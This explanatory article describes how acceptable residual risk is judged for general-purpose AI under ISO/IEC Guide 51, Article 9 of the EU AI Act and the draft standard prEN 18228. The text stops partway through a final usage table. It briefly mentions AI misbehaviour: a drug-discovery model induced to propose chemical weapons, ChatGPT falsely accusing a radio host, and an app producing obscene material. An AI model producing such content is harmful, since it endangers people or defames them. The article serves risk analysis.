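# How acceptable residual risk is set for general-purpose AI systems without a fixed use

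## Residual risk and why an unfixed use complicates it

Residual risk is the risk that remains in a product after its maker has applied safeguards. No safeguard is perfect, so lifts, medicines and kitchen appliances all carry some residual risk, and safety rules commonly require somebody to judge whether it is acceptable. That judgement normally starts from the product's intended use, meaning what people will do with it, who they are and where they will use it. General-purpose AI systems have no single intended use. The same chat assistant may explain a blood test, draft a tenancy agreement and mark an essay, so its supplier has to judge its residual risk without that starting point.

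### Harm, hazard, risk and what remains

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish for people who draft safety standards. According to the ISO/IEC catalogue, they confirmed the guide as current in July 2025. The guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and residual risk is the risk that remains after measures to reduce it are in place.

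The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act) defines risk using the same two components, but its list of definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, does not include harm, hazard or residual risk. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard meant to support the Act, treats harm as including both injury to health and safety and interference with fundamental rights, such as the right to education. Damage to property or the environment counts where it can affect people. Harm from AI is therefore broader than harm from a household appliance, because it can occur without physical injury.

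(The word "risk" has a second life in management. In the general standard ISO 31000, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, explain, it means the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, and that effect can be a welcome one. A company can manage risk in that sense by passing it to someone else, which leaves its users no safer. The safety sense, risk to people, is the one that matters here.)

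With an electric kettle, for example, the hazard is the boiling water, which hurts nobody while the kettle is at the back of the worktop. The guide calls it a hazardous situation when someone is exposed to the hazard, such as when the kettle is near the edge with its cord hanging down and a toddler is in the kitchen. The child pulls the cord (the hazardous event) and the water scalds the child (the harm). The probability of harm therefore has three components, which ISO/IEC list as exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of the event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm.

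Some invented figures make this concrete. Suppose that in a home with a toddler a hot kettle stands within reach 100 times a year, that the child pulls the cord on one such occasion in 10,000, and that half the time an adult gets there first. Then

100 × 1/10,000 × 1/2 = 0.005 scalds per home per year,

or one scald a year for every 200 such homes. Now the maker shortens the cord, and a hot kettle comes within reach only a tenth as often. The rate falls to one scald a year in 2,000 homes. That remainder is the residual risk from this hazard, and its severity has not moved at all: a scald that does happen is as bad as before. Steam and mains electricity leave residual risks of their own, and all of them taken together are the kettle's overall residual risk.

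ISO/IEC put a safer design first in their order of priority because it tends to keep working whatever the user does. Guards and protective devices, such as a locking lid, come second because they can fail and users can bypass them. A printed warning, which the maker could have used instead, comes last because people may not follow it.

### The cycle, and where the intended purpose enters it

Safety engineers follow this reasoning in a set order for every hazard they can find, and repeat it if the result is unsatisfactory. Standards differ in how they divide the work. Ziosi and colleagues count five stages (planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation), and evaluating the risk again once the safeguards are in place makes a sixth step. Planning includes setting the acceptance criteria, which are the rules for which residual risks the assessor may accept. The criteria are set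 before the assessment because an assessor who writes them afterwards can fit them to the result.

| Step | What the assessor does | What the intended purpose supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Fix scope and criteria | Describes the product, its users and its surroundings; decides how much risk will be acceptable | The description itself, and the context for the criteria |
| Identify hazards | Lists what could cause harm in normal use and in foreseeable misuse | The line between use and misuse |
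| Estimate | Works out the probability and severity of each harm | Who is exposed, how often, and what they stand to lose |
| Evaluate | Compares the estimate with the criteria | Nothing new, though both sides of the comparison rest on it |
| Reduce | Changes the design, adds guards, informs users | Which safeguards will hold: an employer can train staff, while a kettle-maker cannot train households |
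| Evaluate again | Compares the residual risk with the criteria; checks that no safeguard has created a new risk | The same context as before |

The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The Act defines several other terms by reference to intended purpose. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that can be expected to result from human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Performance is a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so strictly speaking, one cannot say whether a system without an intended purpose works.

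Product law has long relied on a product's purpose, with good reason. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) gives the example of geotextiles, the permeable fabrics that builders lay in the ground to reinforce or drain it. A manufacturer must meet one European standard to sell the fabric for roads and another to sell it for dams, even though the fabric may be the same. The paper also describes a French case in which a court cancelled the sale of a pony that had nothing wrong with it but was two centimetres too tall to enter the competitions the buyer wanted it for.

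How much error is acceptable in software also depends on its use. Boine and Rolnick observe that an error rate nobody minds in an app that recognises songs could be intolerable in one that screens job applicants. They were writing about drafts of the AI Act, the first of which appeared in April 2021, ten months after the release of GPT-3, a language model with no particular purpose.

### Model, system and use

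"The AI" can mean a model, a system or a use. A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary between model and system unclear in most of them. It proposes that the model is the trained parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and the architecture that arranges them, while the system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. A use is what someone does with the system, such as a particular teacher marking a particular class's essays.

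A system built on a general-purpose model is not always general-purpose itself. The European Commission's *Recital 100*, an explanatory passage of the Act, counts a system as general-purpose when the model gives it the capability to serve a variety of purposes. A company can build a product that only checks invoices on a model that also writes poetry and computer code, and that product has an ordinary intended purpose. Its assessor can follow the table above more or less as it stands, which is difficult for systems that can still serve many purposes.

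The layers also matter for tracing where a hazard comes from. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese court case about AlienChat, an app that produced obscene material. The court held the app's developers responsible, not the maker of the underlying model, because components the developers had added led the model to produce the material. An assessor who examined only the model could have missed the problem.

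Risk in the safety sense appears only at the third layer, because nobody is exposed to the system until somebody uses it. The AI Act partly reflects this. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025) summarises the law as regulating AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. A laboratory can test capabilities before release, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that these tests measure what a model can do and cannot by themselves express risk. Risk also depends on how many people are exposed and how vulnerable they are, which capability tests don't measure.

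### What goes missing when the use is open

The same mistake can cause different harm depending on where an AI system is used. Suppose a user asks an assistant to convert a figure, and it returns 5 instead of 0.5. In a quiz, the player loses a point. On a hospital ward, where the figure is a drug dose in milligrams, the patient gets ten times the correct amount. In the admissions office of a school that gives places to the nearest applicants, the figure is the distance in kilometres from a child's home, and the child misses out on a place.

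Suppose the assistant makes this slip once in every 1,000 conversions (the figures are again invented). A quiz app that runs 100,000 conversions a year gives 100 wrong answers, which most players will soon forget. A hospital that runs 10,000 gets ten wrong doses. If pharmacists and nurses catch nine of them, one patient takes a tenfold dose, which for some drugs is fatal. An admissions office with 2,000 applications gets the distance wrong for two children, and quite possibly nobody catches either error, because the families see a refusal but not the distance. Nobody is injured there, yet the European Commission's *AI Act* overview places AI that may determine access to education in the same high-risk category as AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery.

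A tester cannot work out residual risk from the error rate alone, however precisely it is measured. The risk also depends on who is exposed, on how many occasions, how likely someone is to intervene and how severe the outcome is. These all depend on the setting, which the provider of an open-ended system does not know. Ziosi and colleagues similarly note that for the most capable general-purpose systems, it can be unclear what the downstream effects are and who will bear them.

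Averaging the risk over all uses still gives an unreliable estimate, because the mix of uses can change. If a system does a million conversions a year and 1 per cent of them are drug doses, an error rate of one in 1,000 produces ten wrong doses among the 10,000, before anyone checks them. If more nurses start using the system and the share rises to 2 per cent, there are twenty. The risk to patients has doubled, although the system, its error rate and its laboratory results have not changed.

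An unfixed use also complicates the earlier and later steps of the cycle. Misuse means use outside the intended purpose, so if that purpose has no limits, nothing counts as misuse, and the nurse's question about a dose becomes ordinary use. Acceptance criteria are also hard to set, because the draft standard from CEN-CENELEC has providers set them in the context of the intended purpose. A single criterion covering both quizzes and drug doses would be much too strict for quizzes or dangerously lax for drug doses.

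A kitchen knife's safety can be assessed despite its countless uses because nearly all of them share one hazard, a sharp edge, and the worst it can do is much the same whether the user is slicing bread or opening a parcel. With a general-purpose AI assistant, however, the hazard depends largely on what the answer is about and what the user does next, and both change from one request to another.

There are two existing ways to supply an intended use when none is fixed, but neither goes far enough. The ISO/IEC guide says that if a product comes without instructions, its intended use is whatever "generally understood patterns of usage" suggest. That works for a rope, but the ways people use an assistant that gains new abilities every few months may change before they become generally understood. A clean record so far is also weak evidence of safety, since the guide warns that few accidents do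 not necessarily imply a low risk. The second way is legal. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, treat a provider as intending high-risk uses if it presents a system as broadly applicable without consistently excluding them. This stops providers from escaping their legal duties by staying vague, but it leaves the assessor with a much longer list of uses and no figures for any of them.

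### Why the evidence does not settle what is acceptable

Even a perfect estimate of a risk would not settle whether the risk is acceptable. The ISO/IEC guide uses "tolerable risk" and "acceptable risk" to mean the same thing, the level of risk accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so something can be safe and still carry some risk. The guide advises against the adjective "safe" where buyers might take it as a promise that there is no risk, and recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet".

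Two competent assessors can agree that the kettle causes one scald a year in 2,000 homes and still disagree about whether that risk is acceptable. The first accepts it because every parent knows that kettles are hot, the short cord has already removed nine-tenths of the danger, and making tea requires water hot enough to scald. The second rejects it because a locking lid would cost little and the person who gets hurt is a two-year-old who had no say. Both have read the evidence correctly, but they give different weight to cost, usefulness and who bears the harm. More data on scalds might correct a mistaken belief about the lid, but it would not settle that disagreement.

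The ISO/IEC guide lists several considerations for judging whether a risk is acceptable, including the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, the product's suitability for its purpose, and cost-effectiveness. It also calls for the tolerable level to be reviewed when new technology or knowledge makes improvement affordable, so a risk once judged acceptable can stop being so even if the product has not changed. Neither the guide nor the draft European standard sets a numerical level. The draft standard requires providers to establish objective criteria but lets them choose the level, within any numerical limits that apply in their field.

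Assessors of a general-purpose system can also disagree because they have different uses in mind, which is harder to notice. Suppose two assessors look at the same error rate of one in 1,000, and one finds it acceptable while the other is appalled. They may hold different values, but it is just as likely that one is picturing a quiz and the other a hospital ward. Until they write down which uses they have in mind, neither can tell which kind of disagreement they are having.

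## Who must judge the remaining risk acceptable, and under what rules

Somebody has to settle disagreements about acceptable risk before a product goes on sale. For high-risk AI systems in the European Union, that is the provider. A system is high-risk if its use is on the AI Act's lists of sensitive uses, such as deciding who gets a school place. (A separate Code of Practice deals with the largest dangers from the most advanced general-purpose models.)

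Under Article 9 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, a risk management system "shall be established" and the remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable" (European Commission, *Article 9*, wording as of 27 July 2026). The paragraphs that create these duties do not name who must carry them out. In *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a legal analysis of the Act in draft, Schuett (2023) points out that Article 16 gives both tasks to the provider.

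### The steps in Article 9

Article 9 makes the safety engineer's cycle a legal duty and applies it to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, a company that sells software for ranking applications to oversubscribed schools must first identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using it as intended, such as a child losing a place because of a wrongly measured distance. It must then estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as an office reusing the ranking to award bursaries. Once the software is in use, the company must also evaluate any risks that show up in the data it collects from the field.

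The provider has to keep repeating this for as long as the system exists. Schuett considers two rounds the minimum, one during development and one before release. On Schuett's reading, a risk counts as known if the provider could have learned of it with reasonable effort, for example from a public database of AI incidents. The required effort should grow with the possible damage, so a provider could hardly ever excuse itself by calling a catastrophe unforeseeable.

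The safeguards follow the order in the ISO/IEC guide. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, "in as far as technically feasible". Where it cannot eliminate a risk, it adds controls as appropriate. Finally, it informs the organisations that use the system (deployers) and trains them if needed. Schuett gives the example of a language model that produces abusive text. Its provider could first fine-tune the model (train it further to behave differently), then filter out abusive text it still produces, and then tell users about the remaining risk.

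The provider judges the remaining risk only after that. The residual risk from each hazard must be acceptable, and so must the overall residual risk. A provider therefore cannot approve a system with one serious danger because its average risk is low, or a system whose many small risks add up to too much. Schuett concludes that a provider who cannot reduce the risk to an acceptable level must stop developing and deploying the system.

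Much of this depends on the system's intended purpose. Before release, the provider must test the system against predefined metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" suited to that purpose. The duty to adopt safeguards also refers to the risks of intended use and does not mention misuse, although a later paragraph on reducing risks seems to cover both. How much the provider must do about a particular use could therefore depend on whether that use counts as intended, which is often unclear for a general-purpose system.

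### What the Act leaves open

Article 9 does not set an acceptable level of risk or give a method for finding one. The provider must set thresholds for its tests, but it chooses them itself, and they limit errors rather than harm. Schuett, writing about the draft, which had the same gap, said that further guidance was urgently needed and that the academic literature had no answer to questions such as how fair is fair enough.

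The Act is also unclear about whose values should count. Schuett uses the ISO/IEC guide's definition, in which acceptability depends on the current values of society, and infers that a provider cannot simply apply its own appetite for risk. That is a reasonable inference from a law meant to protect the public, but Article 9 does not mention society's values or give the families in the admissions example any part in the judgement. It also doesn't specify whether a system's benefits can offset its risks, or whether a benefit to one group can offset harm to another.

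Paragraph 3 has an odder gap. It limits the whole article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or technical information. It makes sense to exclude dangers outside the provider's control, such as a school that ignores appeals, but read literally, the limit also excludes any risk that nobody knows how to reduce. Judging acceptability matters most for those risks, so a cautious provider would include them anyway.

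### How the wording changed

The Commission's April 2021 proposal was stricter, at least as written. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) compares it with the amendments from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and from the European Parliament. The final Act contains parts of all three.

| Subject | Proposal of 2021 | Final Act |
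|---|---|---|
| Risks to identify | Known and foreseeable | Known and reasonably foreseeable |
| Limit on the risks covered | None of this kind | Only those the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or technical information |
| Safeguards to adopt | "Suitable" | "Appropriate and targeted" |
| Reduction through design | "As far as possible" | "In as far as technically feasible" |
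| Risk from each hazard | "Any residual risk" must be acceptable | "The relevant residual risk" must be acceptable |
| Telling users about accepted risks | An explicit duty in Article 9 | No such sentence in Article 9, which refers to the information duties in Article 13 |

The Council introduced the limit on the risks covered. It also wanted to confine the article to the risks "most likely to occur", which would have excluded rare disasters, but that phrase is not in the final Act. Parliament added the phrases "reasonably foreseeable", "appropriate and targeted" and "technically feasible".

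Parliament wanted risks to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", with experts and outside stakeholders involved where relevant. It also wanted providers to weigh safeguards against the system's potential benefits. The negotiators adopted none of these changes. They loosened the rules on which risks to look for and how far to reduce them, but left the rule on the final judgement almost as the Commission had drafted it.

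### Whether cost may count

Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought "as far as possible" was unworkable, and they had seen it used in European medical device law, where the phrase came from. That law says manufacturers need not reduce a risk if doing so would worsen the balance between benefit and risk. The European Commission left that definition out of its AI proposal. In 2010 it had also objected to a medical device standard that let manufacturers consider cost, and the standards body later clarified that manufacturers could not take economic considerations into account in Europe.

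This caused confusion because a manufacturer can always take one more precaution. The bodies that certify medical devices complained that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop. Some consultants advised their clients to keep weighing costs, but in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino feared that AI companies would adopt the same practice, which is a poor basis for trustworthy AI.

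One proposal is a test of reasonableness, like the one courts use in negligence cases. A court considers how likely and how severe the harm is, what a precaution would cost, and how much it would interfere with a useful activity. For example, a speed limit of five kilometres an hour would prevent most road deaths, but hardly anyone wants one because it would make driving much less useful. Under this test, a product's remaining risk may be too high for the good it does, even when its maker has done everything possible to reduce it.

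An obvious worry is that this approach leaves difficult value judgements to engineers whose employer saves money whenever they resolve a doubt in its favour. Fraser and Bello y Villarino respond that providers should resolve doubts in favour of caution, and that regulators and affected people should have a say in what is acceptable. They add that "as far as possible" also requires value judgements, and in practice leaves them to technical committees and to the "state of the art", which may amount to whatever the largest companies are doing. Their example was Google, which was worried about falling behind OpenAI and had announced that it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take.

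Invented figures show how much the wording matters. Suppose the admissions software gets two distances wrong a year. Checking each distance against a second map database costs €1,000 a year and cuts the errors to one every five years, or about €560 for each error avoided. A specially surveyed database would cost another €500,000 a year and cut them to one every fifty years, or about €2.8 million for each further error avoided. Both measures are possible and technically feasible, so a literal reader of either the proposal or the final Act would demand both, while a reader who weighs cost would stop after the first.

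The final Act drops "as far as possible", but this solves only part of the problem. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had warned that "as far as technically feasible" would be practicable only if read together with the reasonableness clauses elsewhere in Parliament's version, and the most explicit of those clauses did not survive. A provider who wants to consider cost can still point to the word "appropriate", and to the limit to risks that it can "reasonably" reduce. The phrase "appropriate balance" in paragraph 4 offers weaker support, because it concerns how to carry out the Act's requirements together. The text probably allows cost to influence the choice of safeguards, but it gives much less support to accepting a serious risk because reducing it would be expensive.

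Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, published in 2026, is more confident. Teichmann reads into Article 9 the rule known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), under which a provider keeps reducing a risk until any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. That would dispose of the surveyed database. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had recommended the same rule as a compromise, and it would work better than a literal reading. But neither ALARP nor gross disproportion appears in Article 9, and the negotiators did not keep even Parliament's milder "reasonably judged". (That omission is not conclusive, as they may have thought the word unnecessary.)

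ALARP would also answer only part of the question. Under it, a provider may stop reducing a risk when no further reduction is reasonably practicable, but the system can still harm too many people. Teichmann agrees that nobody should deploy such a system, and acknowledges that the Act has no numerical threshold for harms such as bias or intrusion on privacy. In Teichmann's view, deciding how much of these harms to accept takes political and ethical judgement as well as technical analysis.

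### The draft standard

prEN 18228, a draft European standard on AI risk management, also gives no number for acceptable risk. It requires objective criteria for acceptability but leaves the level to the provider.

The CEN-CENELEC draft follows the structure of Article 9. It starts with management's responsibilities, staff competence, acceptability criteria and record-keeping. The risk analysis covers the intended purpose, then foreseeable misuse, hazards and estimates. Next come evaluation, testing and risk control, followed by the overall residual risk, a review, and collecting information before and after release. One annex covers fundamental rights and another covers the evidence behind the criteria.

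The draft partly settles whose values count. It makes management responsible for the policy for setting acceptability criteria, so the values are initially those of the company's leadership. It also has separate processes for the criteria on individual risks and on the overall risk.

Requiring objective criteria rules out some evasions, because an outsider can check whether there was no more than one wrong distance in 10,000 applications, but not whether a provider has kept errors "rare". However, the provider could have chosen one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, and either limit would be just as objective. The draft also directs providers to take account of the state of the art, which it describes as what people currently and generally accept as good practice in technology. This is close to what Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected, and their objection still applies because common practice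 in an industry may be too lax.

The standard is not yet in force. On 7 May 2026, CEN-CENELEC submitted it for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies collect comments and vote. Publication is planned for 30 March 2027. SFS's *Ehdotuksen tiedot* (2026) gives Finland's comment period as 10 May to 9 July. Germans could comment on the CEN-CENELEC draft from 11 September to 11 November. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the standard as still under development, although a companion standard on quality management has been published.

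To speed up the AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft can skip the final formal vote if the enquiry goes well. The committee then deals with the enquiry comments in the next version, so even a comment that everyone accepted in 2026 might not change the first edition.

After a standard is published, the Commission will check whether it accurately reflects the Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If it does, and the EU's Official Journal lists it, providers who follow the standard get a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume they meet the legal requirements it covers. For prEN 18228, that presumption would naturally extend to the process. It is harder to see how it could protect a provider's choice of acceptable risk level, because the standard doesn't set one.

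### When the duties begin

No provider has to comply with Article 9 yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the supporting standards were late. The Commission moved the deadline for the standards from April 2025 to August 2026, according to a timeline from the Council of the European Union. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties should begin only when standards and other support were available.

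The amending law that followed, the Digital Omnibus, sets calendar dates instead. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), duties start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists directly, including education and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery. If CEN-CENELEC keep to their plan, providers of admissions software will have about eight months between the publication of the standard and the start of their duties.

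### When somebody else becomes the provider

Suppose instead that the city buys no admissions software, and its admissions office sets up a general-purpose chat assistant to rank applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, and this expressly includes general-purpose systems. The office would have to find the hazards, test the system, set the criteria and judge the remaining risk. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one that remains high-risk.

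The office is in some ways well placed to judge the remaining risk. It knows how many families apply, who checks the ranking and how appeals work, none of which the assistant's maker can see. But the office knows little about how the assistant behaves or why it fails.

Article 25 therefore requires the original provider to help. The Digital Omnibus specified that the original provider must hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use can thus leave the office legally responsible for judging a risk without much of the evidence it needs. Another paragraph of the article requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with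 their suppliers on information and technical access, but an original provider that has forbidden the use has little reason to sign one.

It may also be unclear whether the purpose has changed. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, notes that the intended purpose and risk class of general-purpose systems can be harder to discern. If the maker advertised its assistant for every kind of task, the office can argue that ranking applicants was always part of the purpose. The Commission's draft guidelines support that argument, since they treat such a maker as intending high-risk uses unless it consistently excludes them. If the maker did exclude them, the duty falls on the office. Sales material that the child's parents have never seen may therefore determine who must judge the risk to the child's school place.

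### The American framework

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 9. Its best-known guidance is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published in January 2023. The framework defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. It does not prescribe a tolerance, and it notes that the right level depends on the context and may change over time. If a system's risks are unacceptable, it advises organisations to stop developing and deploying the system until they can manage those risks.

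A public authority doesn't set the number in either system, but the systems differ in which reasons can justify it. An American software company that follows the NIST framework could record that it tolerates two misplaced children a year because complaints are rare and refunds are cheap. The framework wouldn't make that choice unlawful, though another law might. Once the European duties apply, a provider that gave those reasons would have assessed the wrong risk, because Article 9 concerns the danger to the children, not the cost to the company. The provider could still decide that two a year is acceptable, but it would have to defend that figure as a judgement about harm to other people.

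## Listing the uses to assess when the developer has fixed none

The first practical step is to list the uses to assess, but the list for a general-purpose system cannot be complete. Boine and Rolnick point out that such a system has too many uses for its developer to choose training data and tests to suit each one. Some uses are also unexpected. Boine and Rolnick describe researchers who used a language model to reproduce the scores of COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

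Without a list of uses, assessors tend to fall back on risks that could arise in any use. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, observed that discussion of general-purpose models had settled on generic risks, such as hate speech and leaks of personal data. Those risks are real, but they are hard to turn into checks that an outsider can verify unless they are tied to a concrete scenario.

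A provider can draw up a workable list of uses in four ways. It will usually need several of them, because each suits different uses of the same system.

| Approach | What it needs | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the uses | A clear rule, technical limits that enforce it, and a count of what gets past them | A few recognisable uses are too dangerous, or too hard to assess |
| Group uses into classes | Evidence of what people do, and somebody who knows each setting | Many people use the system for similar everyday purposes |
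| Test what the system can do | Specialists, and testers who try to make the system misbehave | A single misuse could be catastrophic, however rare it is |
| Leave the assessment to the deployer or the builder of the final product | Documentation, access for testing, and the skills to use both | The final product has a narrow purpose and a competent organisation controls it |

### Restricting the uses

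The quickest way for a provider to shorten the list is to prohibit some uses. For example, it can ban using its assistant to rank school applicants or screen CVs in its terms, and then remove those uses from the list.

Boine and Rolnick describe a May 2022 draft of the AI Act that would have applied most of the duties for high-risk systems to providers of general-purpose systems, but exempted those who explicitly excluded high-risk uses in their instructions. They expected providers simply to add the exclusion to their terms. The Council replaced that draft within months, but providers still had an incentive to exclude such uses. In January 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that some providers were already excluding high-risk uses in their acceptable-use policies to reduce their exposure to regulation.

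Banning a use in the terms of service does not protect people from its risks. A clerk who pastes 2,000 school applications into a chat window to have them ranked has probably never read the terms, and the ban doesn't make the ranking more accurate. In the ISO/IEC order of priority, such a ban is at best a printed warning, the lowest-ranked measure. It may even leave the children worse off, because under Article 25 it can make the admissions office responsible for the risk while excusing the developer from helping.

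A ban on a use counts if the provider enforces it and measures the result. The provider could enforce it with a filter that recognises and refuses such requests, or by suspending accounts that keep making them. Measuring the result is harder, because the number of refusals covers only the requests the filter caught, so the provider also has to look at what got through.

Suppose that in one month a filter correctly refuses 9,000 requests to rank applicants and lets through 10 million requests of all kinds (invented figures). Reviewers read a random 20,000 of those 10 million and find two that rank applicants. Scaled up, that gives

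10,000,000 × 2/20,000 = 1,000 forbidden requests that got past the filter.

On this estimate, the filter stopped 9,000 out of 10,000, or 90 per cent. But the estimate is based on a count of only two. With the usual 95 per cent margin of error, the true number that got past could be anywhere from about 120 to 3,600, and the filter's success rate could be anywhere from 71 to 99 per cent. The reviewers would need a much larger sample before anyone relied on the 90 per cent figure. They may also miss an office that calls the children "candidates" and leaves out the word "school".

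Even at 90 per cent, the provider cannot remove the use from its list, because a thousand rankings a month still take place and each may cover hundreds of children. An enforced ban only lowers the frequency listed for that use. The provider still has to assess the remaining rankings and how refusals affect people with harmless questions about admissions.

### Grouping foreseeable uses into classes

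Most uses are not worth banning, and there are far too many to assess one at a time. An assessor can group them into classes if the uses in each class expose similar people to similar harm and the same sort of person could catch a mistake. "Unit conversion" is a poor class because it includes both people playing a quiz and hospital patients. A better class is "drug doses that nurses work out on a ward where a pharmacist checks them". Doses that parents work out at home belong in a separate class because no pharmacist checks them.

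The AI Act's list of sensitive uses can supply some of the classes, but Boine and Rolnick point out that harm also occurs in settings that nobody would call sensitive. ChatGPT, for example, falsely accused an American radio host of embezzlement. Ziosi and colleagues add that companies may game a classification to reduce their regulatory burden, and that a system misclassified as low-risk can get the wrong scope from the start.

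The main weakness of grouping is that it covers only the uses somebody thought of, and people are worst at thinking of misuse. Ziosi and colleagues found that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. They class this as a shortcoming in implementation, not a lack of scientific consensus, so part of the remedy is for organisations to write the scenarios out.

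*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), known as the Berkeley profile, adapts the American NIST framework for developers of large models. It makes listing uses easier because its minimum steps include identifying reasonably foreseeable "uses, misuses, and abuses" and their likely effects on people, including on their fundamental rights. It also advises developers to keep track of important risks that they cannot yet measure, which are otherwise easy to drop from the list.

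The other is a catalogue from the AI Standards Lab, a research group. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) is designed as a checklist of things that can go wrong with general-purpose AI, from the collection of training data to the effects on society, along with possible countermeasures. One entry concerns people who label training data in a field they do not know, so someone assessing a homework assistant might check whether the people who marked its practice answers could do the mathematics. Gipiškis and colleagues warn that the list is not exhaustive, and they do not rank the risks. Because the list consists mostly of causes, it can help an assessor identify the hazards of a use, but the assessor still has to find the uses.

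### Testing what the system can do

Another approach is to test what the system can do, regardless of its purpose. Boine and Rolnick mention researchers who got a drug-discovery model to propose 40,000 possible chemical weapons. No list of intended uses would have included this, but a tester who tried to make the model produce poisons could have found it before release. Barrett and colleagues recommend this kind of adversarial testing, in which testers act like attackers.

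Capability testing suits dangers of this kind because one successful misuse is enough to cause the harm, so its share of traffic hardly matters. Developers of the most advanced models base their risk tiers on such tests.

The approach works badly for everyday harm. A system can treat school applicants unfairly without any remarkable ability, and Ziosi and colleagues consider criteria based on capabilities poorly suited to risks to fundamental rights. The results are also less reliable than they seem, because what a system can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. A model that fails a test on its own may pass when given a search engine.

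### Leaving the assessment to the deployer

The organisation that deploys a system knows the setting, so it may seem the natural choice to do the assessment. Medical technology has a precedent in IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software. As Pouget and Zuhdi describe it, the standard requires manufacturers to assess any off-the-shelf software they build into a device. Manufacturers start with the supplier's documentation and, where it is inadequate, add their own controls, risk analysis and tests.

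That works for a manufacturer with engineers and a device that does one thing. Boine and Rolnick doubted that it would work for schools, courts and emergency services, whose uses are often high-risk. They thought such bodies might ignore the rules, avoid general-purpose systems, or try to comply. To comply, these bodies would need to get access to the training data, write the technical documentation and, in most cases, train the model further. Boine and Rolnick thought few local administrations could do this.

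Skill is only part of the difficulty. Consumer chat often has no deployer, just a person at home. Where there are many deployers, each sees only its own cases. If one model makes the same dosing mistake in 500 hospitals, each hospital may see a single error and attribute it to chance. Barrett and colleagues therefore want developers to look for correlated failures, which are errors that occur in many places at once because they all use the same model.

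The Berkeley profile sensibly divides the work by giving each organisation the assessment tasks for which it has enough information and ability to act, or substantially more than others in the chain. In the admissions case, the maker would measure how often the assistant gets a distance wrong, and the office would work out how those errors affect families.

Tasks can still fall between the two. Ziosi and colleagues report that there is no standard way to list the components a system depends on or to say who is responsible for the connections between them, and that this creates blind spots. For example, a software firm might connect an accurate assistant to an accurate map service using its own code, which passes on miles as kilometres. Neither supplier would find the error by testing its own product. The assessor should therefore name somebody to test each connection.

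### Finding out what people do with a system

An assessor without usage data can start with what the large providers publish. In a 2025 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, OpenAI's researchers used software to sort ChatGPT messages into 24 topics. Tutoring and teaching made up 10.2 per cent of messages, which makes education one of the largest uses. Advice on relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9 per cent, which the researchers called "fairly small", according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*.

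*Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) and *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) report newer figures from OpenAI. Anthropic (2026) compared usage in November 2025 and February 2026 in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its assistant Claude. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* covers an earlier edition of the index.

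| Use | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, practical guidance (includes tutoring) | 28.3% (2025 paper) | 28.1% (2026) |
| ChatGPT, writing | 34% (July 2024) | 21% (2026) |
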